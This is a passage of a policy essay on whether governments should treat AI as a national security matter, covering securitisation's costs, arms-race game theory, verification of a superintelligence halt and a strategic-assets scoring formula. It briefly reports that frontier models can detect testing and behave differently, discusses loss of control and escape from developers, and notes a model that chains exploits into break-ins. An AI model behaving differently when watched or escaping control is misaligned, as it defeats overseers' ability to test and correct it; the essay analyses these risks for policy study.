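The reply also treats an intervention as more extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal law-making. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. A ban on releasing a model, imposed by executive order because criminals might misuse it, has all three.

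Recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, would be a bigger problem for the framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework is correct "unless and until" some such discontinuity occurs, but was not very worried about one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes coding agents that can already write and edit entire files, and warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI would spread slowly. The models of 2026 have made automated research look much closer than it did when Narayanan and Kapoor first wrote. Outside hacking, though, they have not yet provided evidence that a lead in the laboratory turns into national power without wide adoption.

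### The costs of securitisation

Leicht listed five drawbacks of treating AI as a security matter. The best supported is the loss of expert and democratic oversight. Officials can use secrecy to dismiss outside experts and to remove decisions about risks and benefits from public accountability altogether. According to Leicht, by August 2026 the American government planned to classify its designations of frontier models and had refused to publish its framework for access to them. Voters cannot easily judge decisions they are not allowed to see. Companies keep secrets too, and the public usually knows only what a developer chooses to publish about an unreleased model, but a legislature can order companies to disclose more.

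Leicht's claim that securitisation is irreversible goes too far. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the United States once imposed export controls on encryption and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions. More recently, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which took the model off the market, but it returned within weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #175*, welcomed its return but noted that the precedent remained. Leicht's later description is more accurate: officials reverse most measures only partly, and some restrictions usually remain. He also doubts that encryption is a good guide, because code can cross any border while frontier AI depends on huge datacentres and the government's goodwill. Emergency powers over AI are therefore probably reversible, but only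 with difficulty, which is a good reason to give them an expiry date.

Leicht's argument about conflict is weaker. He fears that restricted access to frontier AI would create inequalities between countries large enough to cause war before any state had gained a decisive advantage. But he wonders whether the same instability would arise if everyone saw AI as a civilian achievement. It might well, since a government that fears an American superintelligence has reason to do so whoever owns it. Unequal access is a more certain harm, although companies also cause it. Anthropic offered only limited access to its strongest hacking model through its Project Glasswing programme, and the government stopped it when it wanted to widen that access.

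The Fable 5 episode was probably too short to provide evidence of damage to the industry, such as lost investment or slower progress. Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*, reports that more than 30 professionals signed a letter citing international competition and the need to patch network vulnerabilities. The letter is evidence of what they feared, and its point about patching is a good one, because banning a model that finds flaws also takes it away from the people who would fix them. Too little security can also hurt the industry if rivals steal its work. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that protecting the labs is a national security responsibility and should not be left as a private business decision. A government could protect the labs without taking control of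 their research.

Finally, Leicht warns that open government involvement might harm safety by turning a commercial race into a military one and encouraging everyone to cut corners. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, also warn of weakened risk thresholds, the limits on how much danger a society will accept. But they note that engineers still judge safety-critical and defence systems by thresholds established in Cold War analyses of nuclear systems, so security programmes can produce careful engineering.

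Narayanan and Kapoor's history of commercial races provides a better reason to fear a military one. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all neglected safety until regulators made them bear the cost. A government can do this to companies on its own territory, but nobody has similar authority over two rival states. A commercial race is therefore safer only if the government actually restrains the companies by law.

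### Predictions that help bring securitisation about

In 2025 Leicht thought that confident predictions of securitisation were partly causing it, without anyone having to decide that it was a good idea. Influential people announce that the security state will soon take charge of AI. Researchers and advocacy groups who want to stay relevant then rewrite their proposals in security terms, funders pay for that work, and officials find plenty of security policies ready to adopt and few civilian ones.

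Several groups gain from making such predictions. Leading labs could become entrenched defence contractors. Companies that sell AI to the military could win multi-year contracts. Alexandr Wang's Scale AI had recently received a landmark one when Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Safety advocates might persuade Republicans to regulate AI as a strategic weapon, which Republicans would never do if they saw it as a commercial product. Leicht suspects that other people predict government intervention just to say that AI will be a very big deal.

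These motives are a reason to check the predictions carefully, but they do not make the predictions false, and Leicht allowed that he might be wrong about how soon AI would matter to national security. In his later account of American policy, events also prompted much of the government's response. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for instance, became involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. PRIO's *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* reports that the launch of ChatGPT likewise surprised British policymakers, who scrambled to fit AI into their existing cybersecurity frameworks. Predictions may therefore have influenced how governments responded more than whether they responded.

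### Leicht's change of view in 2026

In May 2026 Leicht predicted that access to frontier AI would become scarce and selective. By August, in *Locked Down*, he expected securitisation to happen whatever its critics said. He still disliked the prospect, but he now considered the security risks very real and the case for acting on them too persuasive to defeat head-on.

Most of the change had come without new legislation. The administration told labs that it wanted a say in their releases, and they agreed, partly because they feared something worse and partly because their own models alarmed them. An executive order on AI and cybersecurity then assigned the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, to define which models concern national security, and created a "voluntary" arrangement for the government to see models before release. Leicht expects officials who see a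 model weeks early to find reasons for delay, and each new scare to lead to another restriction.

Leicht would divide the new powers so that no single part of the government holds them all. He thinks civilian agencies should stay involved in testing, because Congress and the public can supervise them more easily than intelligence agencies. He also wants Congress to pass a law soon, even a modest one, and favours the FRONTIER Act proposed by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte. He fears that a law written after a crisis would only strengthen the executive, as the PATRIOT Act did. Independent evaluators outside government should do much of the technical work, because if they were better at it, officials could hardly claim that only the intelligence agencies were competent. Leicht also wants protection for whistleblowers and an investigator for AI incidents, modelled on the board that investigates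 American plane crashes.

One forecast gives some support for worrying about the executive in particular. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys its controllers. Most of that risk involves a head of government, and routes involving only a company leader account for about 8 percentage points. The post acknowledges that its numbers come largely from gut estimates, so they are better evidence of one forecaster's priorities than of the size of the danger.

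The plan's heavy dependence on Congress may be its weakest part. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* argues that AI naturally favours the executive, which can act quickly and as one body, over a legislature divided by party. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht himself said that many policymakers were still avoiding the issue and would probably not feel compelled to act until 2027, after the midterm elections. That is later than *Locked Down* recommends.

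Leicht's own objection from 2025 also applies to his new forecast, because a prominent sceptic who calls securitisation certain makes resistance look pointless. He seems aware of this, and declined to describe the most aggressive measures a president could take for fear of helping to bring them about.

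## The view that superintelligence endangers every state alike

People who hold this view agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could threaten a country's survival, but they think governments should protect humanity rather than one nation. If the makers of a superintelligent system lost control of it, their own country would be in as much danger as its rivals. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But rival states have often failed to act together against common dangers.

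### Why great powers fail to act together

In a 2009 article, Buzan and Wæver developed the idea of macrosecuritisation, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state, such as a civilisation, a political bloc or all of humanity. A successful macrosecuritisation ranks above ordinary national rivalries and restrains them, but it does not have to unite the great powers. In the Cold War, each superpower claimed to be defending a whole bloc and its way of life, which limited quarrels among allies but did nothing to end the conflict between the superpowers. Aschenbrenner's appeal to the "free world" is closer to this Cold War pattern than to a defence of humanity.

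In a 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten attempts to make states treat something as a threat to all of humanity. The threats included biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming and AI. A few attempts partly succeeded. The others failed because the great powers never agreed that humanity was in danger and that the danger came before other concerns. In those cases, the competing view that the danger was another country prevailed.

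*Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) includes the attempt to put atomic energy under international control as one of its cases. An American government report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June. In a speech the paper quotes, Baruch, an official of a great power, spoke of saving humanity, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

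The plan's terms were less universal. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment of a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb and destroy existing ones first, and to set up controls afterwards. Neither government would accept the other's order. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

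*Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in* (Rendall, 2026) builds on Sears's account. Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, the institutions that had grown up around the bomb made it hard to remove. Rendall adds that nuclear deterrence is unlikely to fail in any given year, so each government can leave the problem to the next.

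This history fits Sears's thesis, but it is weaker evidence that national framing caused the failure. Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb whatever Baruch had said, and a bitter rivalry can produce both the national framing and the refusal to cooperate. Sears also defines failure as a response too weak to remove the danger, which makes it easy to find failure wherever states kept competing. In the case of AI, no state has a superintelligence to give up, which removes the quarrel over who disarms first, but there has also been no event like Hiroshima to convince doubters of the danger.

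### The case against Aschenbrenner's framing

Gideon Futerman, a researcher at Oxford, used Sears's thesis in 2024 to argue that *Situational Awareness* was dangerous as well as mistaken. Futerman counts 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Three of the essay's seven uses of "existential" refer to a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. Futerman thinks the essay helps create the race it predicts, and that it rules out a pause or a joint international project almost without argument.

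The word counts show little beyond emphasis. A better objection is that Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use some of it for safety would require Washington to suppress the sense of emergency it had needed to build the lead. Officials who believe that national survival depends on staying ahead will be reluctant to stop for six months. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and American officials later feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

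Even if Futerman is right about this, it does not follow that governments should securitise AI on humanity's behalf. Futerman accepts that much safety work, such as setting technical standards, belongs in ordinary politics and does not require declaring an emergency.

### How a race could make the racer less secure

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for restraint on the basis of national self-interest alone. They grant the two assumptions behind a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that, under those assumptions, a racing state faces war, loss of control and the collapse of its own political system.

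To have a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a state must be able to prevent nuclear retaliation. China would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it before it was finished, perhaps even with small nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk:

- China has not noticed how important superintelligence is. Then it is not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
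- The United States keeps the project secret. This is unlikely, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China expects to win. Then the race is close, and there is no lead to spend on safety.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to turn the same threat of attack into a deterrent. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack becomes much more likely if the rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself. The risk of war therefore seems small now but serious late in a race.

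Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage, the state is also more likely to lose control of it, though they don't estimate the probability. If AI improved gradually, rivals would catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability. Such a jump would leave the least time to develop methods of control, and the methods that worked on weaker systems may stop working. A system that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army too. Testing may not give enough warning, because, as Rendall and colleagues report, frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently.

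A similar argument applies to power at home. The few people in charge of such a system would be stronger than Congress, the courts and the police, as well as foreign armies. Those institutions could not enforce a decision against the project, though Aschenbrenner trusts them to restrain it. A race would make the project faster and more secret, so the public might learn of it too late to object. The danger would remain if states cooperated, because a single international project would also have a few people in charge. The argument is therefore a stronger case against building superintelligence at all than for building it jointly.

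The case depends on two assumptions. It is strong against Aschenbrenner, who holds both. It has little force against Mitre or Ding, who doubt that being first matters so much, but they have no reason to want a crash programme anyway.

### Whether states would prefer a mutual halt

Supporters of a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back whenever p exceeds one in nine. That threshold is very low, but it depends on invented payoffs.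 If a state got 11 instead of 2 for racing alone, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

Sears thought that any state that valued its survival should want to remove threats to humanity, since no state can outlive humanity. Katzke and Futerman disagree. Suppose the American government sees a 10% chance that its own project ends in disaster, and a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence if America does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will build superintelligence. An agreement would change that decision only if it lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

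Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad losing control must be before two self-interested states would stop. A safe win is worth 1. Losing safely to the rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and an uncontrolled superintelligence costs both sides C. Racing is safe with probability s, which they set at 0.85. A state will keep to a mutual pause if

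C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with σ at 0.1, a mutual pause is stable only if disaster is at least about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. When this ratio is between 1.6 and about 8.9, a mutual race is also stable, and which one happens depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced. Doubling σ lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can then be confident that a sprint would succeed.

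The formula is a problem for Aschenbrenner's hope of negotiating from a comfortable lead. As the gap widens, the leader becomes more willing to stop but the laggard becomes less willing, and the laggard's threshold rises towards 4.2. The exact figures mean little because the model is so simple, with one decision, two players and a fixed 15% risk. But it does identify the main disagreement, which is over how much worse extinction is than defeat. If leaders think the two are equally bad, C is zero and they race.

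### Proposals for a halt

The mildest proposal is for talks between American and Chinese officials and technical experts. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, want the two sides to agree on the dangers and on how to check compliance. Such an agreement could lead to an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

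Others want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for this in its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed. The institute's polling found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the institute, say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this, but that poll dates from 2023 and found that 61% saw AI as a risk to humanity, not that they opposed developing superintelligence.

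Rendall and colleagues list newer plans, including the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* and William MacAskill's proposed global convention to govern an intelligence explosion, both from 2026. Some writers would give an international body a monopoly on advanced AI research, much as the plans of 1946 would have done for atomic energy. Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions would last, and recommend joint safety research because it might succeed even if the other measures fail. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety.

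In October 2026 all of these were still proposals. The month before, President Trump had played down calls for a slowdown and declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, but their main examples are the summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. China's position is less clear. Rendall and colleagues find no public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Critics of a ban point to the Chinese company Alibaba, which has announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. That is a company's plan rather than a state programme, though China's public behaviour can't rule out a secret state programme.

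### Cheating and verification

Aschenbrenner's objection to arms control, that a state cheating in secret could win within months, applies to all of these plans. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which Sears counts as a partial success, gives this objection some support. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining. The treaty survived partly because biological weapons gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a cheating state one.

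Katzke and Futerman base their answer on research on arms control. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. This is easiest when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when few parts of the army and the economy depend on it. General-purpose AI meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest datacentres and nothing yet depends on superintelligence. Satellites, outside auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring built into chips could together make such a project hard to hide.

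This answer is too optimistic about how easily a superintelligence project can be told apart from ordinary commercial work, since companies can develop more advanced AI in the same datacentres that serve their customers. A cap on the size of training runs would be easier to verify than a ban on superintelligence, because an inspector could measure a run's size far more easily than judge its purpose. But the cap would not work for ever. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder, and Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available hardware will eventually be enough to build superintelligence.

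The best reply to Aschenbrenner is that a state that cheats on the treaty also risks losing control, and does so while working in secret and in a hurry. That deters only governments that believe in the risk, so the treaty needs enforcement against those that don't. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that states should be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike, whereas Katzke and Futerman hope that the prospect of conflict would be enough.

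### What security agencies could do

Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, treats humankind as what security should protect and mutual restraint as one way to protect it, but still counts nation states among the main security actors. Any treaty would need their intelligence agencies, which already know how to monitor construction sites, energy use and the movements of scientists.

Because the same agencies have a duty to their own country, they would be tempted to use inspections to steal a rival's methods, and to hide dangerous results at home that other developers need to know about. After 1945, scientists who favoured international control lost influence once the security establishment took charge of atomic policy. Rendall and colleagues recall a more encouraging precedent from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices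 that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. American officials shared it because an accident on either side would have hurt both countries.

A security policy for humanity could also be oppressive. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security* whether the idea would safeguard humanity or globalise power. An emergency declared on behalf of everyone could justify wider powers than a national one, and no electorate could vote to end it. Security agencies are best placed to monitor an agreement, but diplomats and legislatures should decide its terms. An agency whose job is to find foreign threats will tend to see superintelligence as a race between states.

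## The view that only some AI capabilities and inputs should be securitised

A government could treat a few parts of AI development as security matters and leave the rest to ordinary law. It might guard the weights of the strongest models and license exports of advanced chips, but treat a medical chatbot like any other product. People who favour this approach can reject Aschenbrenner's national project and still accept that some uses of AI are too dangerous to leave to the market, but they need a way to decide which parts of AI development to treat as security matters.

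In early 2025 a critic of Aschenbrenner proposed one selection. The critic thought it was probably too late to stop governments from securitising AI, but denied that progress towards superintelligence was a threat in itself. People decide what counts as a security matter, so they can still decide which aspects of AI to include. The critic picked out three that seemed likely to cause a war or a loss of control:

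- unrestricted open release, in which a developer publishes the weights of a powerful model for anyone to download and run
- rapid acceleration of AI capabilities
- the integration of AI into weapons and the military industry

The critic argued that if officials treat every advance as a threat, rivals will race over every advance. The critic's example was the reaction to DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025. Commentators worried that its developer was Chinese, but the critic thought they should have worried more about the open release of its weights. Few people noticed when, at about the same time, OpenAI's o3-mini became the first model to reach "medium" risk on the company's own scale for autonomy, which covers self-improvement and the ability to escape the developer's control. The example shows how a national framing can direct attention, though the critic did not identify any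 harm that R1 had made possible.

The Australia Group, a club of countries, is a precedent for controls this narrow. It has coordinated export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons since 1985, and China has remained an important part of the world's biotechnology industry.

Some of the three items on the list are more useful to a legislator than others. Armed forces already work under security rules, so including weapons changes little. Publishing a model's weights is a single act that a law could define. Acceleration is much harder to regulate separately, because nearly everything a frontier lab does contributes to it.

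### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The critic supported the proposal with an analogy to nuclear weapons. Strategic nuclear weapons have the range and power to destroy an enemy's industry and leadership, while tactical ones are usually smaller and meant for the battlefield. According to the critic, this distinction arguably let governments regulate tactical weapons strictly, to prevent escalation, and keep strategic ones for deterrence. Similar categories might help with AI.

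The history is closer to the reverse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2022), the strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow from the 1970s to 2010 limited only long-range missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. A separate treaty of 1987 eliminated land-based missiles of shorter and intermediate range. The other large cuts in tactical weapons came from voluntary pledges. President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical weapons from overseas bases and ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. The United States finished its withdrawals by mid-1992. Russia was much slower to destroy its warheads, and in 2022 it still had between 1,000 and 2,000, while the United States had about 230.

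The line between strategic and nonstrategic weapons also blurred. Some early Soviet submarine missiles could fly only about 500 miles but counted as strategic because the submarines patrolled near the American coast. The United States called its own intermediate-range missiles in Europe nonstrategic, although they could hit central targets in the Soviet Union. In 2019 the US Navy began putting low-yield warheads on long-range submarine missiles. A year earlier, Secretary of Defense James Mattis had told Congress that there was no such thing as a tactical nuclear weapon, because using any nuclear weapon would transform a war. France classifies all its deployed nuclear weapons as strategic, according to NTI's *tactical nuclear weapons*.

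The last of the treaties, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Under it, the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of their weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). The treaty expired in February 2026. An American official defended letting it lapse by pointing to weapons it did not cover, namely Russia's tactical weapons and China's growing arsenal, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

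The analogy still supports a modest version of the selective view. Two hostile powers regulated part of their arsenals for decades without agreeing about the rest. This was possible because each could count the other's missiles, bombers and submarines. Governments could count AI chips and large datacentres in much the same way, but not dangerous capabilities.

### A test for strategic assets

A more systematic way to choose comes from Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*. Jeffrey Ding, whose theory of technological diffusion supports the commercial view, wrote it with Allan Dafoe, who then directed a centre for AI governance at Oxford. They wanted to explain which goods and technologies deserve attention from the highest levels of a state, and proposed a formula:

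strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. Freight transport contributes more to an economy than high fashion does, so it scores higher.

An externality is a side effect, good or bad, that the people making a decision do not fully capture or bear. For example, a company that invents a basic technology cannot charge everyone who later benefits from it, so it will invest less than would be best for the country. Branches of the armed forces can neglect side effects too, as when the German navy worked on radar during the 1930s without sharing what it learned with the air force. This factor is low when an asset's owner already has the right incentives, however powerful the asset is. Ding and Dafoe say that even nuclear weapons may score low if the states that own them already take all their effects into account.

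Nationalization here means the degree to which the side effects favour one nation over its rivals, not state ownership. For example, most of the benefits of a railway stay in the country that builds it, whereas an advance in basic medicine soon helps patients everywhere.

The factors are multiplied because an asset needs all three to be strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but most countries can easily make or buy one, so it creates no externality that needs a government's attention. A new brewing technique might be hard for competitors to learn, but brewing is too small an industry to affect national power. The international fusion project ITER is important and would be extremely expensive to duplicate, but its 35 member countries will share the results. Each of these could get a respectable score if the factors were added, but multiplying them gives a score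 close to zero because one factor is near zero.

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which an asset can produce a rivalrous externality, meaning one that favours a nation over its rivals.

- **Cumulative.** Experience, scale and high costs protect whoever is ahead, and private investors may be unwilling to pay for years of catching up. Aircraft engines since 1945 are the example. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, Chinese firms still trailed the leading producers despite government support.
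- **Infrastructure.** The asset makes many other industries more productive, and its builders capture only some of the gains. American railways between 1850 and 1890 let workers move, factories reach distant customers and fresh food travel to cities.
- **Dependency.** A country relies on a few suppliers and has no good substitute, while individual buyers ignore what a cut-off would cost the nation. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. The British blockade stopped the shipments, and Germany might have lost the war much earlier if its chemists had not developed synthetic nitrogen.

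These logics imply different policies. If AI is like the railways, a government should help as many industries as possible to use it, and secrecy would waste most of its value. If AI is more like aircraft engines, protecting the leading producers makes more sense. Protecting producers can also conflict with exploiting a rival's dependence on them. American firms had about half the world market for chip-making equipment in 2021, so an export ban could exploit China's dependence on them. But those firms would lose sales, and their Japanese and European competitors could use the extra business to catch up.

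A high score is therefore not enough to justify exceptional measures. A legislature can subsidise a railway through an ordinary vote, even when the railway is a strategic asset. Ding and Dafoe warn against moving straight from identifying an asset to intervening in its industry, because governments waste money and attract lobbyists. The formula is more useful for ruling things out, because governments often call an entire industry strategic when only a few of its products are, as American officials did during their rivalry with Japan in the 1980s.

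### Scoring the parts of AI

The scores below, from 0 to 1, are illustrative. Ding and Dafoe use only ones and zeros in their own examples, though they regard all three factors as continuous.

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Strategic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Frontier model weights, kept secret | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
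| Published medical findings | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Frontier model weights, openly published | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Consumer AI applications | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

Chips score high on every factor. All three of Ding and Dafoe's logics apply to them, since few companies can make the best ones, many industries use them, and buyers have few alternatives. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), two countries control about 90% of the computing power the world uses to develop and run frontier systems. Medical findings are as important as chips, but anyone can read them.

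Secret model weights come second. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes them as representing billions of dollars of research and attracting growing interest from foreign states. If a spy steals a company's weights, the company suffers a commercial loss but does not bear all the harm to its country's security, so it will probably spend too little on guarding them. Weights score lower than chips on nationalization because a file is far easier to copy than a chip factory, and foreign companies can train similar models.

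Woodward and Rogoyski describe how British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to conquer. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the exercise once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. The American developers had a clear lead, but theirs were not the only models that could break into a weakly defended network. Open models improve quickly, so any score based on such a comparison will soon be out of date.

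Publishing weights completely changes their result. As *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, published weights can spread around the world within hours. They then no longer favour one country much. Consumer applications, such as a photo editor or a shopping assistant, score low throughout. Their makers and customers capture most of the benefits, and the applications don't make any country much stronger than another.

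Small errors in the scores make a large difference once the scores are multiplied. If all three scores for chips are wrong by 0.1 in the same direction, the result could be as low as 0.45 or as high as 0.90. The range for secret weights is 0.28 to 0.63, which overlaps with the range for chips, so we cannot tell from these scores which of the two is more strategic. Both still rank above medical findings, which reach only 0.20 even if every score is 0.1 too low.

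The scores also depend on what governments do. The United States, which owns the satellite navigation system GPS, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate for years and afterwards kept the ability to switch it off in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that this possibility alone led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Restrictions on chips or models could have the same effect by giving countries that depend on them a reason to develop their own.

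The American government briefly adopted a rule that fits these scores well. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The same rule limited how much computing power most countries could import, with exceptions for 18 close allies. It drew strong criticism, including from allies outside that group, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

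### Dangers that the formula misses

Ding and Dafoe's formula gives almost no weight to a harm that falls on every country alike. They give ozone a zero for nationalization because its loss would hurt all nations, even though it is important, involves a large externality and has no good substitute. The danger that an openly published model helps a small group release an engineered virus would have a strategic level of 0.05 if it scored 0.05 for nationalization, even with full marks for importance and externality. That is below the level of published medical findings. A superintelligent system that escaped everyone's control would score about the same.

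Ding and Dafoe designed the formula to identify what matters in competition between states, so this result is not a mistake. They note that assets with low nationalization may still deserve a government's attention for their absolute benefits. But a state can't use the formula alone to decide what to restrict. The critic of 2025 can be right to rank open release among the greatest dangers even if the formula is also right to rank openly published weights among the least strategic assets.

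Leaving nationalization out of the calculation makes more sense for dangers of this kind. Openly published frontier weights would then score 0.72, the product of their importance and externality. Nationalization still helps a government decide what kind of measure to take. A government has reason to keep an asset from its rivals when nationalization is high, which is the situation theories of relative gains describe. If nationalization is low, secrecy achieves little and the case for sharing safety information with rivals is stronger.

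Some AI capabilities can both give a state an advantage over its rivals and endanger every country. A model that finds flaws in software can help a state attack its rivals or repair its own networks before rivals attack them. If criminals obtain the same model, hospitals and banks in every country are in danger. A government might reasonably keep such a model secret but share the flaws it finds with the people who can fix them, including those abroad.

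### How the assessment of 2021 has aged

Ding and Dafoe applied their framework to AI in 2021 and considered the infrastructure logic the most important. They compared AI to electricity and expected that, if AI followed the path of earlier general-purpose technologies, it would take decades and many complementary inventions to diffuse effectively. Electric power, for example, spread through manufacturing only with the help of the steam turbine, which came about a decade after the dynamo.

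Companies have started using AI faster than that comparison might suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski report that by 2026 large firms were building frontier models into software development and security work. When Anthropic had to withdraw its most advanced models that June, some businesses had to stop mid-task. But effective diffusion requires more than early use, and the unremarkable American economic figures of spring 2026 were consistent with a slow transformation. Five years is too short to test a forecast about decades. The forecast also assumed that people would have to make the complementary inventions. If AI systems do much of that work, the history of electricity will be a poor guide to the speed of change.

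Their treatment of the cumulative logic looks more dated. Their economic examples were data platforms such as Facebook and Amazon, which attract more users as they improve. They doubted that armies could keep a long lead in applications built on open civilian research, such as image recognition. But the strongest American models are now closed, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. That keeps most newcomers out, but it protects the leading labs from one another much less. A Google employee made a similar point in a leaked 2023 memo, arguing that no lab had a lasting advantage.

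Ding and Dafoe also thought the dependency logic received too much attention. That logic has since become much more pressing for countries without a frontier lab, because the United States has shown that it can cut off access to a model as well as to chips. AI therefore has stronger cumulative and dependency features in 2026 than it did in 2021. This helps the case for guarding chips and secret weights, but the case for spreading ordinary applications widely is no weaker.

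### Whether a general model can be divided

Selective securitisation requires governments to separate the dangerous parts of AI from the rest. Chips are fairly easy to separate because they are physical objects with serial numbers. Capabilities are harder, because one general model may write software, explain biology and plan a cyberattack. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge a version of this problem when they leave open whether "strategic" should apply to a single innovation, a class of techniques, a system or a whole sector.

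Hacking is perhaps the hardest capability to restrict separately. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train its Mythos model on security tasks, and that its hacking skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic say they were most alarmed that Mythos could turn software flaws into usable attack tools and combine those tools into a complete break-in. Both steps are programming, so a rule against models that can hack would in practice restrict models that program very well, which are also the models companies most want to buy.

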